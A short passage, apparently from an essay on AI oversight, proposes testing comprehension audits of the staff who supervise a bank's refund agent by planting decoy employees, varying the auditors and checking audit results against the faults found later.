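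A pilot could deal with both problems by including some people known not to understand the work, on the same principle as planted errors. For example, the bank could give three employees from another department an hour with a summary of the refund agent, then have auditors examine them alongside the real team without knowing who belonged to which group. If the auditors passed the three employees, the questions would be too easy.

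Over time, a comprehension audit could become a formality. Lin and colleagues warn that when an organisation rewards speed, people give formulaic answers to questions that should make them think. If the bank's auditor asked the same ten questions every year, staff would soon share a list of answers. Changing auditors and asking about recent cases would help. The bank could also compare audit results with the faults it later finds. If teams that pass let through as many faults as teams that fail, the bank should change the audit or stop treating a pass as evidence of good oversight.
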